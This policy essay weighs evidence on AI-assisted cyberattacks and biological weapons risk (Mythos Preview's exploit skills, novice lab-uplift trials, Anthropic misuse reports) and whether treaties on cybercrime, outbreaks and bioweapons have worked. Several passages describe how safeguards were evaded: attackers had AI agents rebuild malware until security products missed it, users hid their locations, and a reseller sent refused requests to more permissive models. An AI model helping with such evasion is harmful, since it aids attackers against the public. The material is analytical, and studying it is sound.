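Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the model, working on its own, had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and had combined several flaws into single attacks.

A program called Project Glasswing gave the selected organizations access so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had equally good tools. It offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the work. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls this "differential access", meaning that some users get a capability before others.

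Skeptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating the cyber capabilities of its Mythos model. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compared the company's claims with the public evidence. It treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills, because an attacker needs both and a model may be better at one than the other.

The evidence on exploiting flaws was clear. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Claims that the two models were equal were based on results for an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or on tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

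It was harder to tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organizations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing paid for much of the extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a data-transfer program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages were probably raising fewer false alarms overall and being better at telling which flaws were serious. Both save time for the people who check the results.

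A real attack also involves many steps inside a network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement in simulations of such attacks. Mythos Preview completed one simulation in three out of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. But the technology journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. This is somewhat reassuring for well-defended organizations, but WannaCry spread through the many organizations with weak defenses.

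### Attacks with ordinary models

Criminals and spies still used AI despite the limits on access to Mythos Preview, because models on general sale were already useful to them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers in its cyber cases used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are less capable than Mythos.

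One case involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. The attackers broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected login credentials for more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

Anthropic linked another operation to Russian espionage. The group used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malicious software and, if so, to rebuild it until they no longer did. It targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe but also in Asia and North Africa. The group was already skilled, so the case is stronger evidence that AI speeds up experts than that it helps new people launch attacks.

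Anthropic concludes that individuals can now sustain campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier, and that the people running them come from a growing number of countries. This kind of evidence would support the first premise, but Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, and nobody knows how much the attackers would have achieved without AI.

Attackers exploit only a small share of the flaws that researchers record, so the jump in recorded flaws in April and May doesn't mean an equal jump in attacks. But a patch can help attackers at first, because they can study it to find the flaw and then attack users who haven't installed it. WannaCry's makers struck two months after Microsoft released a patch. As models get better at writing exploits, users will probably have less time than that. Epoch AI expects that users would need to patch much faster if abilities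 like those of Mythos became widely available.

The claim that AI makes it easier to start a cyberattack from anywhere is therefore well supported, at least for theft, spying and extortion. The evidence is less direct for computer viruses, since none of the attacks described here involved a worm that spread around the world by itself. But WannaCry and NotPetya both depended on an exploit stolen from the NSA, and a model that writes good exploits could let the next attacker do without a stolen one.

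### Beginners in the laboratory

AI does much better on written tests of biology than it does at helping beginners in a laboratory. Leading models score about 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about virus research, while human experts score about 22%, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). AI also helps people a great deal with work they can do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers gave such tasks to 57 people with little background in biology. Those who used AI were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet, according to a comparison of trials in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

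Growing cells and assembling DNA also take manual skill and judgment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far of whether AI helps novices do such work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, around Boston. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

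Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks resembled the main stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each person was in.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures in general. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. Both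 groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that 77 specialists and skilled forecasters predicted, on average, that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish. Beginners found the work harder than the forecasters expected, and AI helped them less than expected. Even so, nine people with almost no experience completed the core tasks without a teacher, five of them without AI.

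Bad advice from AI explains some of the failures. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), written for the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organization RAND, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. One task was to choose pieces of DNA and join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but only 12 completed the task, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 people had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate at the manual step could therefore have been as high as 41%, about twice the rate implied by the earlier count.

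Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the other participants might have failed at the manual step anyway. More importantly, they found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in the trial. A new trial of the same size with current models might show a larger benefit.

The newest trial is too small to settle the question. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes giving a few participants five hours to plan a reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, using either Beam or the Chinese model Kimi K3. They did no laboratory work, and the results were not statistically significant. The developers concluded that neither model materially helped beginners. But the trial compared the two models with each other, so it can't show how well people would have done without AI.

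It is also unclear how well any trial predicts real attacks. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, says that trials could overestimate or underestimate AI's effect. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But a real attacker might spend longer than eight weeks or get help from someone with experience.

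### Scientists who hid their countries

Trained scientists can make better use of AI's advice, and some have hidden their location to get it. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which users did this while asking Claude for help with research on pathogens or toxins. The company believed the work could support the development of biological weapons.

| Research | Users | What Claude did |
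|---|---|---|
| Changes that could make chikungunya virus spread better or evade immunity | Virologists using an unauthorized reseller | Refused the original requests; later helped edit research papers |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | A researcher in a credible institutional setting | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing, using older or weaker models |
| How relatives of the smallpox virus evade the immune system | A customer of another reseller | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
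| Venom toxins, with medical uses as the stated goal | A state-supported researcher | Helped build a catalog and design software |
| Redesigned toxins | A researcher in a national program | Helped with design and progress reports |

These cases provide little evidence of what the users intended. Anthropic describes them as working scientists and states, "We do not assert that they intended harm." The company doesn't offer Claude in the countries concerned, so a scientist there would have to hide their location to use it even for harmless work. The same research can also lead to vaccines and treatments. The smallpox-related proposal, for example, aimed to remove a gene and confirm that this made the virus less harmful to mice.

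There were some warning signs. The chikungunya proposal described civilian research but placed it at a military institute, and the researcher who redesigned toxins told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Scientists may not know what their own work is for. Many who worked for Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, believed their research was basic or defensive. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, so outsiders can't easily check its judgments.

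All five users or groups appear to have had scientific training already, so the cases are weak evidence that AI lets people without such training make pathogens. Anthropic judged that its AI's help with the bird flu research was mainly clerical. When the company looked at 30 days of use by institutions linked to adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

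The cases are better evidence that one company's rules can't stop people elsewhere from getting help. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform in May, but the operator returned within days. The platform's developer also changed the software to send requests Claude would refuse to more permissive models. Stricter rules for one American company would not have prevented that, although rules for all the AI developers involved might have.

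AI help for experts could be very dangerous even if it adds few new places where an attack could start. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that organized groups can combine AI's information with their own skills and equipment. States may gain proportionally less because they start with more, but a modest improvement in their abilities could matter more. Researchers have mostly tested beginners, and GovAI wants them to start developing trials for experts now.

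Expert requests are harder to filter because they look like ordinary science. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology questions on Claude Fable 5 for this reason. That also shut out scientists doing useful work.

### Viruses that AI designed

In September 2025, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that they had used AI to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. The experiment showed that AI can design a whole working viral genome, not just alter a gene or two.

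The study did not show that AI can design a virus that would cause a pandemic. The scientists started from a well-studied virus with a very small genome, and they had left viruses that infect people and animals out of the AI's training data. They could also test hundreds of designs quickly and safely on bacteria, but nobody could run that many tests of how well a virus spreads among people. The work also depended on experts to choose, build and check the designs, so it is weak evidence of what a beginner could do.

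In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, the biologist Kaelber (2026) argues that AI can't invent a dangerous virus from nothing, but that it already helps moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses. One reason is that fewer designs fail. In the related task of designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, about one design in a thousand worked in 2022. By 2025, the best methods succeeded about half the time. At that rate, a small team can make progress without the budget to test thousands of designs.

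Kaelber adds that the most important tools for this work are specialized biology models, not chatbots, so safeguards on frontier models would do less to prevent biological attacks than cyberattacks. But GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can now operate these specialized tools, which makes them easier for beginners to use and lets experts try many more designs. Agents might also help people remove safeguards, for instance by retraining a biology model on data its developers deliberately left out. A rule that covered only general-purpose frontier models could therefore miss part of the danger.

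### Materials, skill and delivery

An attacker with a design for a pathogen still has to make it. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, writes that this requires manufactured DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and that AI has not yet removed these barriers. Governments can strengthen some of them, for example by requiring DNA suppliers to check orders.

Laboratory skill is the barrier that researchers dispute most. Writing for SecureBio in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, so they can judge the techniques well, but perhaps not how hard a beginner would find them. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a study by Google,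 Google DeepMind and MIT which found that AI still helps professional researchers less with experiments than with other work.

Automation could reduce the skill a person needs to get a biology experiment done. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn ordinary written requests into experiments and run the equipment. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that people still set it up, prepared the chemicals, restocked supplies and dealt with some breakdowns. AutoDNA's demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells or animals. Somebody with skill still has to run the laboratory, and that person could refuse a suspicious request.

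Delivery is less of an obstacle to starting an epidemic than to using a toxin, because infected people spread a contagious pathogen themselves. But the attacker couldn't control where it went. NotPetya damaged Russian companies, and a contagious pathogen would be even more likely to spread back to the country that released it. This gives most governments a strong reason not to use one, but it might not deter a person who wanted to kill as many people as possible.

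AI gives trained scientists useful help, but there is only weak evidence that it lets beginners make a pathogen. For now, a biological attack would probably have to start where there are skilled people and a laboratory, whereas someone can launch a serious cyberattack from almost anywhere with an internet connection. That difference may not last, since the largest laboratory trial tested models that are now more than a year old. One warning sign Panjabi is watching for is someone without advanced training using AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert.

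## Have global rules on cybercrime, disease and biological weapons worked?

Countries that enforced the main cybercrime treaty suffered fewer attacks, though some of those attacks seem to have moved elsewhere. The global rules on disease and biological weapons have worked less well, because they rely on governments to report their own outbreaks and nobody checks whether governments obey the ban on biological weapons.

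One argument for global AI controls is that they could be modeled on the global rules on cybercrime, disease and biological weapons, so it matters whether those rules changed anyone's behavior. This is hard to tell because we can't observe what would have happened without them.

### The Budapest Convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, opened its Convention on Cybercrime for signature in Budapest in 2001. Countries that join must criminalize certain acts, including breaking into computers, damaging data, and distributing tools made mainly for those purposes. They must also give police the power to preserve and collect electronic evidence, and help other members with investigations and extraditions. Countries outside Europe can join. The Philippines, which had no law to use against the suspected author of ILOVEYOU, joined in 2018.

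The duty to help matters because electronic evidence disappears quickly. Suppose French police trace an attack to a server in Canada, whose owner deletes its records after a few weeks. A formal request for those records could easily take longer. Under the convention, French police can call a 24-hour Canadian contact point and ask it to have the records preserved while the formal request goes through.

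A state can join with reservations, which exempt it from particular duties. Members that break the rules face no penalty. The convention needed only five ratifications to take effect, which it did in July 2004, and 81 states had ratified it by 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Russia, China and North Korea were not among them.

The convention is a limited model for AI rules because it requires countries to punish people who carry out attacks, whereas most proposals for AI would bind developers before anyone attacks. A general-purpose AI model is not made mainly for crime, so a company that released one would not normally break the laws the convention requires.

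### Did it reduce attacks?

The best evidence comes from Hui, Kim and Wang (*Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation*, 2017). They studied distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many computers flood a target with traffic until it can't serve its real users. Their data covered 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. By the end of that period, 23 of them had ratified and begun to enforce the Convention on Cybercrime.

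The attackers in these cases put random false return addresses on their traffic. The victims' computers replied to those addresses, and some of the replies reached unused parts of the internet, where researchers could count them. This method locates the victims but not the attackers, so Hui and colleagues measured whether the convention protected computers in the countries that enforced it, not whether it stopped people there from attacking others.

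They compared the number of victims in each country before and after it began to enforce the convention with the numbers in other countries on the same days. They adjusted for factors such as national income, the quality of government and the number of computers online. Enforcement reduced attacks by at least 11.8%. According to a summary by Hui's university, HKUST, the reduction was up to 68.7% in countries that joined without reservations.

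Twelve of the 23 countries had made reservations, and those that opted out of international cooperation had no such reduction. Countries that reserved the right not to preserve stored data for other members had more victims. This suggests that attackers worried about the help police could get from abroad, not just the law itself.

The benefit seems to have grown with time. These figures convert the study's estimates into percentages.

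| Time since a country began enforcing | Change in victims, compared with no enforcement |
|---|---|
| First year | −19% |
| Second year | −24% |
| Third year | −38% |
| Fourth year | −67% |

The later figures rest on fewer countries, since only early members had been enforcing for three or four years by 2008. The results also varied by calendar year. In 2004, enforcing countries had about 28% more victims than the model would otherwise predict, and in 2005 there was no clear difference. The reductions began in 2006, at about 23%, and reached 34% in 2008. Police may have needed time to learn to use the new arrangements, but something else that changed around 2006 could also explain part of the drop.

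Hui and colleagues tried to rule this out with several other tests. The reduction was about 44% when they compared only countries that began enforcing in 2006 with countries that never did, and 13% when they looked only at members of the Council of Europe, which are more like one another than like the rest of the world. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. Governments also choose when to ratify, and those that do may be improving their defenses in other ways at the same time.

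The researchers also collected posts from a hackers' forum, where some users thought about foreign law. One advised others to route attacks through a country that would not hand over its records. Another explained that American prosecutors had failed to convict "some dude in the Philippines" because his worm was legal there. Others weren't worried, and one wrote, "No one ever gets caught so it doesn't matter." At least a few potential attackers, then, thought the way the treaty's drafters hoped they would.

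### Why the result favors both wide and partial agreements

The study found that attacks shifted from countries that enforced the convention to countries that did not, an effect called displacement. Among countries that did not enforce it, those with a larger share of their network connections to enforcing countries had more victims. Suppose victims in member countries fell from 1,000 to 882, but 100 of the 118 attacks they avoided hit other countries instead. Members would have about 12% fewer victims, but the world as a whole would have only 18 fewer.

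Displacement is a good reason to want wide membership, since attackers would have fewer places to turn to. Enforcement also helped a country more when more of its connections went to other enforcing countries. According to HKUST, the researchers concluded that without global enforcement the effect on cybercrime would be ambiguous at best.

However, a partial agreement can still protect its members. Fewer than a quarter of the countries in the study enforced the convention, yet those countries had fewer victims. Countries outside the agreement also had a selfish reason to join, because the attacks were moving toward them. Most treaties on shared problems instead give countries a reason to stay out, because outsiders can benefit without joining.

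National laws seem to have helped too. During the study period, 46 of the countries passed their own cybercrime laws without ratifying the convention. In all but one of the tests in the study's appendices, countries with more domestic cybercrime laws had fewer victims. This is evidence against the claim that national controls cannot protect even a country's own citizens. However, these laws punished attackers and did not regulate a technology.

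The same protection is unlikely to extend to computer viruses or pathogens. A denial-of-service attacker chooses the target and can easily pick one in another country, but a worm or pathogen spreads to whoever is vulnerable, as NotPetya did. A country that punished attackers severely might deter them from targeting it, but it could still suffer from an outbreak aimed at someone else.

The study is also old, and criminals have since begun selling denial-of-service attacks by monthly subscription. In December 2018, police from several countries together seized 15 of the largest such services. The number of attacks fell but recovered within a few weeks.

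### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

Russia disliked the Budapest Convention and campaigned for a replacement at the United Nations. In 2019 the General Assembly voted to begin work on one, and it adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime on December 24, 2024. The convention opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, and states can sign it until December 31, 2026, according to UNODC, the UN office that serves as its secretariat.

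By December 4, 2026, 96 countries had signed the UN cybercrime convention but only three had ratified it (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). Signing shows that a state intends to join, but the state is not bound until it ratifies. The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect, so seven years after work on it began, it does not yet bind any country.

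The signatories include Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, none of which belongs to the Budapest Convention. Their participation is the main attraction of a global treaty, since American prosecutors blame North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. The treaty would not make either government arrest its own officers, but it might help with ordinary criminals living in those countries if their governments chose to cooperate.

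The three countries that have ratified the cybercrime convention all made reservations. Verdragenbank's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, an entry in a Dutch government treaty database, records that each refused to let other members take disputes to the International Court of Justice. Azerbaijan will treat damage to data as a crime only when it causes serious harm. Qatar rejected three articles, on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images shared without consent, saying they conflicted with Islamic law and its own legislation and values. Vietnam will use the convention as a basis for extradition only with members that do the same.

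Russia also plans to attach reservations when it ratifies the treaty it proposed, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* (2026). Reservations make it easier for a large and varied group of states to join, but the Budapest study suggests that reservations about cooperation can remove much of the benefit.

The United States helped negotiate the convention but has not signed it. In October 2025 a State Department spokesperson said only that the government "continues to review the treaty", according to The Record's *US declines to join more than 70 countries*. Britain, Canada, Australia and about two-thirds of the EU's members have signed.

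Most of the criticism concerns human rights. Under the convention, states would help one another collect electronic evidence about any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if nobody used a computer to commit it. Some governments punish criticism or protest that heavily, and human rights groups fear that they will use the convention to pursue opponents abroad. Technology companies complain that the convention could make criminals of researchers who break into systems to find flaws, and Marcus Hutchins's profession depends on research of that general kind.

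Supporters reply that the text has safeguards, such as letting a state refuse a request if it has good reason to think that the purpose is to punish someone for political opinions. The Record also reports Guterres's argument that the treaty solves a problem for investigators, who often find the criminal, the victim and the data in three different countries. Poorer countries would get training and a permanent network of contacts. No state has used the treaty yet, so nobody can say how well the safeguards will work.

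Governments are already discussing how to extend the UN Cybercrime Convention. A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider a protocol, an additional agreement attached to a treaty. China wants to make it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI, and Russia's draft covers extremism, public disorder and the criminal use of AI (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*). The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint.

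Anjum and Abdalla point out that the convention does not mention particular technologies, so it would already cover someone who used AI to break into a computer. The proposals show a drawback of including nearly every state in a rule on AI. Governments that agree that AI misuse is dangerous may define misuse very differently, and a rule against it could end up restricting speech.

### Reporting outbreaks

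WHO's International Health Regulations are the closest thing to a global rule on epidemics. The current version dates from 2005, two years after China was slow to report SARS, and binds 196 countries. It deals mainly with information. A government must assess an unusual outbreak within 48 hours of learning of it, by asking four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
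3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must tell WHO within 24 hours. A few diseases, including smallpox and new types of human influenza, must always be reported. WHO can also ask a government to confirm rumors and press reports. It can declare an international emergency and recommend what countries should do, but it can't enter a country without permission or punish one that hides an outbreak.

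COVID-19 severely tested these rules. WHO learned of the outbreak on December 31, 2019, from a notice on the Wuhan health commission's website. It asked China for confirmation on January 1 and received information on January 3, although the regulations call for a first reply within 24 hours. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus's genome by early January, but it became public only on January 11. Chinese officials confirmed on January 20 that the virus was spreading between people.

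At the doubling time that Chinazzi and colleagues estimated, a government that acts a week earlier faces about a third as many infections.

WHO was slow as well. Its emergency committee met on January 22 and 23 but could not agree on whether to declare an emergency, and the director-general declared one on January 30. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, an expert group that reviewed the world's response at the request of WHO's members, concluded in 2021 that he could have done so a week earlier. Honest and immediate reporting from China would have given governments more time, but the panel also found that many of them wasted February, waiting to see how the disease developed after they had received the warning.

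The regulations also give countries a reason not to report outbreaks. When South African scientists reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other countries banned travelers from southern Africa within days. The country that reports an outbreak suffers most of the harm from doing so, while everyone else benefits from the warning. Members are supposed to avoid needless restrictions on travel and trade for this reason, but WHO cannot make them comply.

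The regulations appear to have achieved something. WHO learned of the new virus within weeks of the first known cases, and other countries had tests for it before most of them had patients. But no one has an estimate of the regulations' effect comparable to that of Hui and colleagues, partly because almost every country is a member, so there are too few non-members for comparison.

WHO's members amended the regulations in May 2024. The Independent Panel's *It’s time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026) calls the improvements significant and credits them with better detection of health threats and access to money and medical supplies. The United States rejected the amendments in 2025. Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Organization Members ask for more time* (2026) notes that the country then left WHO in January 2026. WHO thus lost a member that was one of its largest funders and is home to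 several leading vaccine makers.

### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

The Pandemic Agreement was meant to fix what went wrong in the response to COVID-19. WHO's members adopted it on May 20, 2025, and WHO describes it as legally binding and the first of its kind. But states cannot sign it yet because they have not finished an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits from studying them. Once the annex is complete, the agreement will still need 60 ratifications to take effect.

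Under the annex, a country that finds a dangerous new pathogen would quickly share samples and the genetic sequence, which companies need to develop vaccines, drugs and tests. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production available to WHO during a pandemic as they produced it, at least half of that as a donation. During COVID-19, many poorer countries shared data and then waited behind rich ones for vaccines.

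Negotiators began work on the annex in July 2025, missed their deadline of May 2026 and received another year to finish. After a ninth round of talks in November, they repeated their commitment to do so by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

Governments disagree mainly over how firmly to tie access to samples and data to the sharing of benefits. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that African countries insist neither can go ahead at the expense of the other. They propose that countries or regions keep control of their own samples and data. A manufacturer would get access only after accepting the country's terms and signing a contract with WHO to share the benefits.

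One objection is that manufacturers may be able to get genetic sequences anyway, so poorer countries have less to bargain with than they think. Pakistan answered that data being available "somewhere" differs from lawful access that countries can trace, and that governments will share more readily if they can see what they get in return. Medicines Law & Policy blames the agreement's main text, where developing countries failed to get firm commitments to share patents, technology and know-how. They are now trying to get those commitments in the annex.

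At the November meeting, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told negotiators that "a pathogen threat anywhere can become a threat everywhere". No government seems to have disputed this, and Bengio and others base their case for global AI rules on essentially the same premise. Even so, and despite the memory of a pandemic that killed millions of people, governments failed for more than a year to agree on what they owed one another. Bengio's plan for AI, which offers benefits in return for monitoring, would need a similar bargain.

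Even a finished agreement would leave most decisions to states. The text gives WHO no authority to order lockdowns, vaccination or limits on travel, so a government that joined could still do as New Zealand did and close its border against WHO's advice.

### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. They must also prohibit these activities within their own territory. The treaty took effect in 1975, and 189 countries now belong, according to Prior (2026) in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*.

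The ban on biological weapons depends on purpose, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The two activities can look identical for a while. Lewis recalls that negotiators once considered limits on breweries, because brewing equipment can produce biological weapons. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task, since a nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which few places have.

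No international body inspects laboratories to check that members of the Biological Weapons Convention comply with it. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block an investigation. Russia was the first to use this procedure, in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of running a weapons program in Ukrainian laboratories. The Council rejected its request for an inquiry.

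The Soviet Union had shown decades earlier how easily a state could cheat. It was one of the convention's three official sponsors, and within about two years of signing it had set up Biopreparat, which hid weapons research behind civilian work on medicines. The wider program employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, even though the same government had proposed the campaign to eradicate smallpox.

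In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Other governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the treaty banning such weapons took effect. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

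In 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would miss serious cheating and could expose secrets from drug companies and biological defense research. Supporters thought that even imperfect inspections would make cheating riskier and more expensive.

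In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. More than a year later, no such system exists. AI could help analysts search scientific papers, trade records and satellite images for signs of a hidden program, but someone would still have to enter the laboratory to find out what the work was for. The accused state would also have to accept the findings of a system that it might not have built and could not check.

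A working group of the Biological Weapons Convention's members has been discussing verification and six other subjects since 2023. After its August 2026 session, the group had five days of negotiation left before it had to report to a conference in 2027, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) from NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. The group made progress on a body to review new science but remained divided over trade in biological materials and equipment. Some states want to make this trade easier for peaceful purposes, while others want to remain free to restrict it. Any member can block a proposal because decisions require consensus.

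Lewis's arguments point toward a small-group agreement on AI rather than global control. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to develop biological weapons, with or without AI, so he would amend existing agreements before writing a new one. He notes that the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement among states, uses thresholds for missile range and payload, but nobody yet knows which measurements of AI models would remain useful for identifying dangerous ones. He also thinks that each additional participant makes agreement harder and that the UN is the wrong place to start, although an agreement without China would have little value.

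No government today openly claims to have biological weapons, whereas several did before 1972, but it is difficult to know how much credit the convention deserves. President Nixon ended the United States' biological weapons program in 1969, before any treaty required it. Biological weapons also act slowly and can backfire, so most armies have little use for them.

### What happens when researchers measure treaties

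These agreements are only a few examples, and anyone can pick others that did better or worse. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties and combined the results of the 82 with the strongest methods.

Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not. Of the features studied that negotiators could change, only a means of enforcement might make treaties more effective. Treaties that worked seemed to do so mainly through early social pressure and changed expectations, and less through slower action by courts and legislatures.

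These findings fit the health regulations and the ban on biological weapons, neither of which has an effective penalty. They also fit the success of the Montreal Protocol, which has trade restrictions. The Budapest Convention is a partial exception, since it appears to have reduced attacks without penalties. Penalties may have been unnecessary because a country that enforced the convention gained some protection.

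The review has several limits. Researchers have measured only a small and unrepresentative share of the world's more than 250,000 treaties. Few treaties provide for enforcement, so the finding about its value is tentative. Countries choose whether to join treaties, and those that join often differ from those that stay out. Many studies found no clear effect, but this does not show that there was none.

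Comparing members with nonmembers can also make a treaty look worse or better than it is. If a treaty changes what companies everywhere produce, nonmembers improve along with members, and the treaty looks useless even though it worked. A treaty that pushes attacks toward nonmembers, as the Budapest Convention seems to have done, looks better for the world than it is.

The review also does not show that adding penalties to a weak treaty would make it strong. States may accept enforcement mostly in agreements they already intended to keep. If so, a penalty clause in an AI treaty could deter other states from joining without changing how cooperative states behave.

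## Can countries protect themselves without a global agreement?

A country can do a lot to protect itself from AI-assisted attacks without a global agreement, mainly by fixing its own weaknesses, but it can't stop people abroad from using models its laws don't cover. Supporters of national control need only show that it provides most of the protection a global rule would, either sooner or with fewer drawbacks.

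### Regulating the companies at home

A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build frontier models, so those two governments know whom to regulate. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025), who later advised the Trump White House, makes this part of his case for domestic rules. He argues that a government can supervise a few large firms without a huge staff, and that their models give it a preview of what many more people will soon be able to do. He expected any given AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year, so governments would have little time before a capability spread. Even a short delay helps if people use it, as with closing a border early in an epidemic.

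President Trump signed an order along these lines on June 2, 2026. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the NSA uses a classified test to measure how good models are at cyberattacks, and its director decides which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. These partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize a licensing requirement.

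The test covers only cyber abilities, so a model would not be covered just for being unusually good at helping people make pathogens. The framework also leaves out open models, and an industry adviser quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said it was never going to be the right tool for Chinese ones such as Kimi K3.

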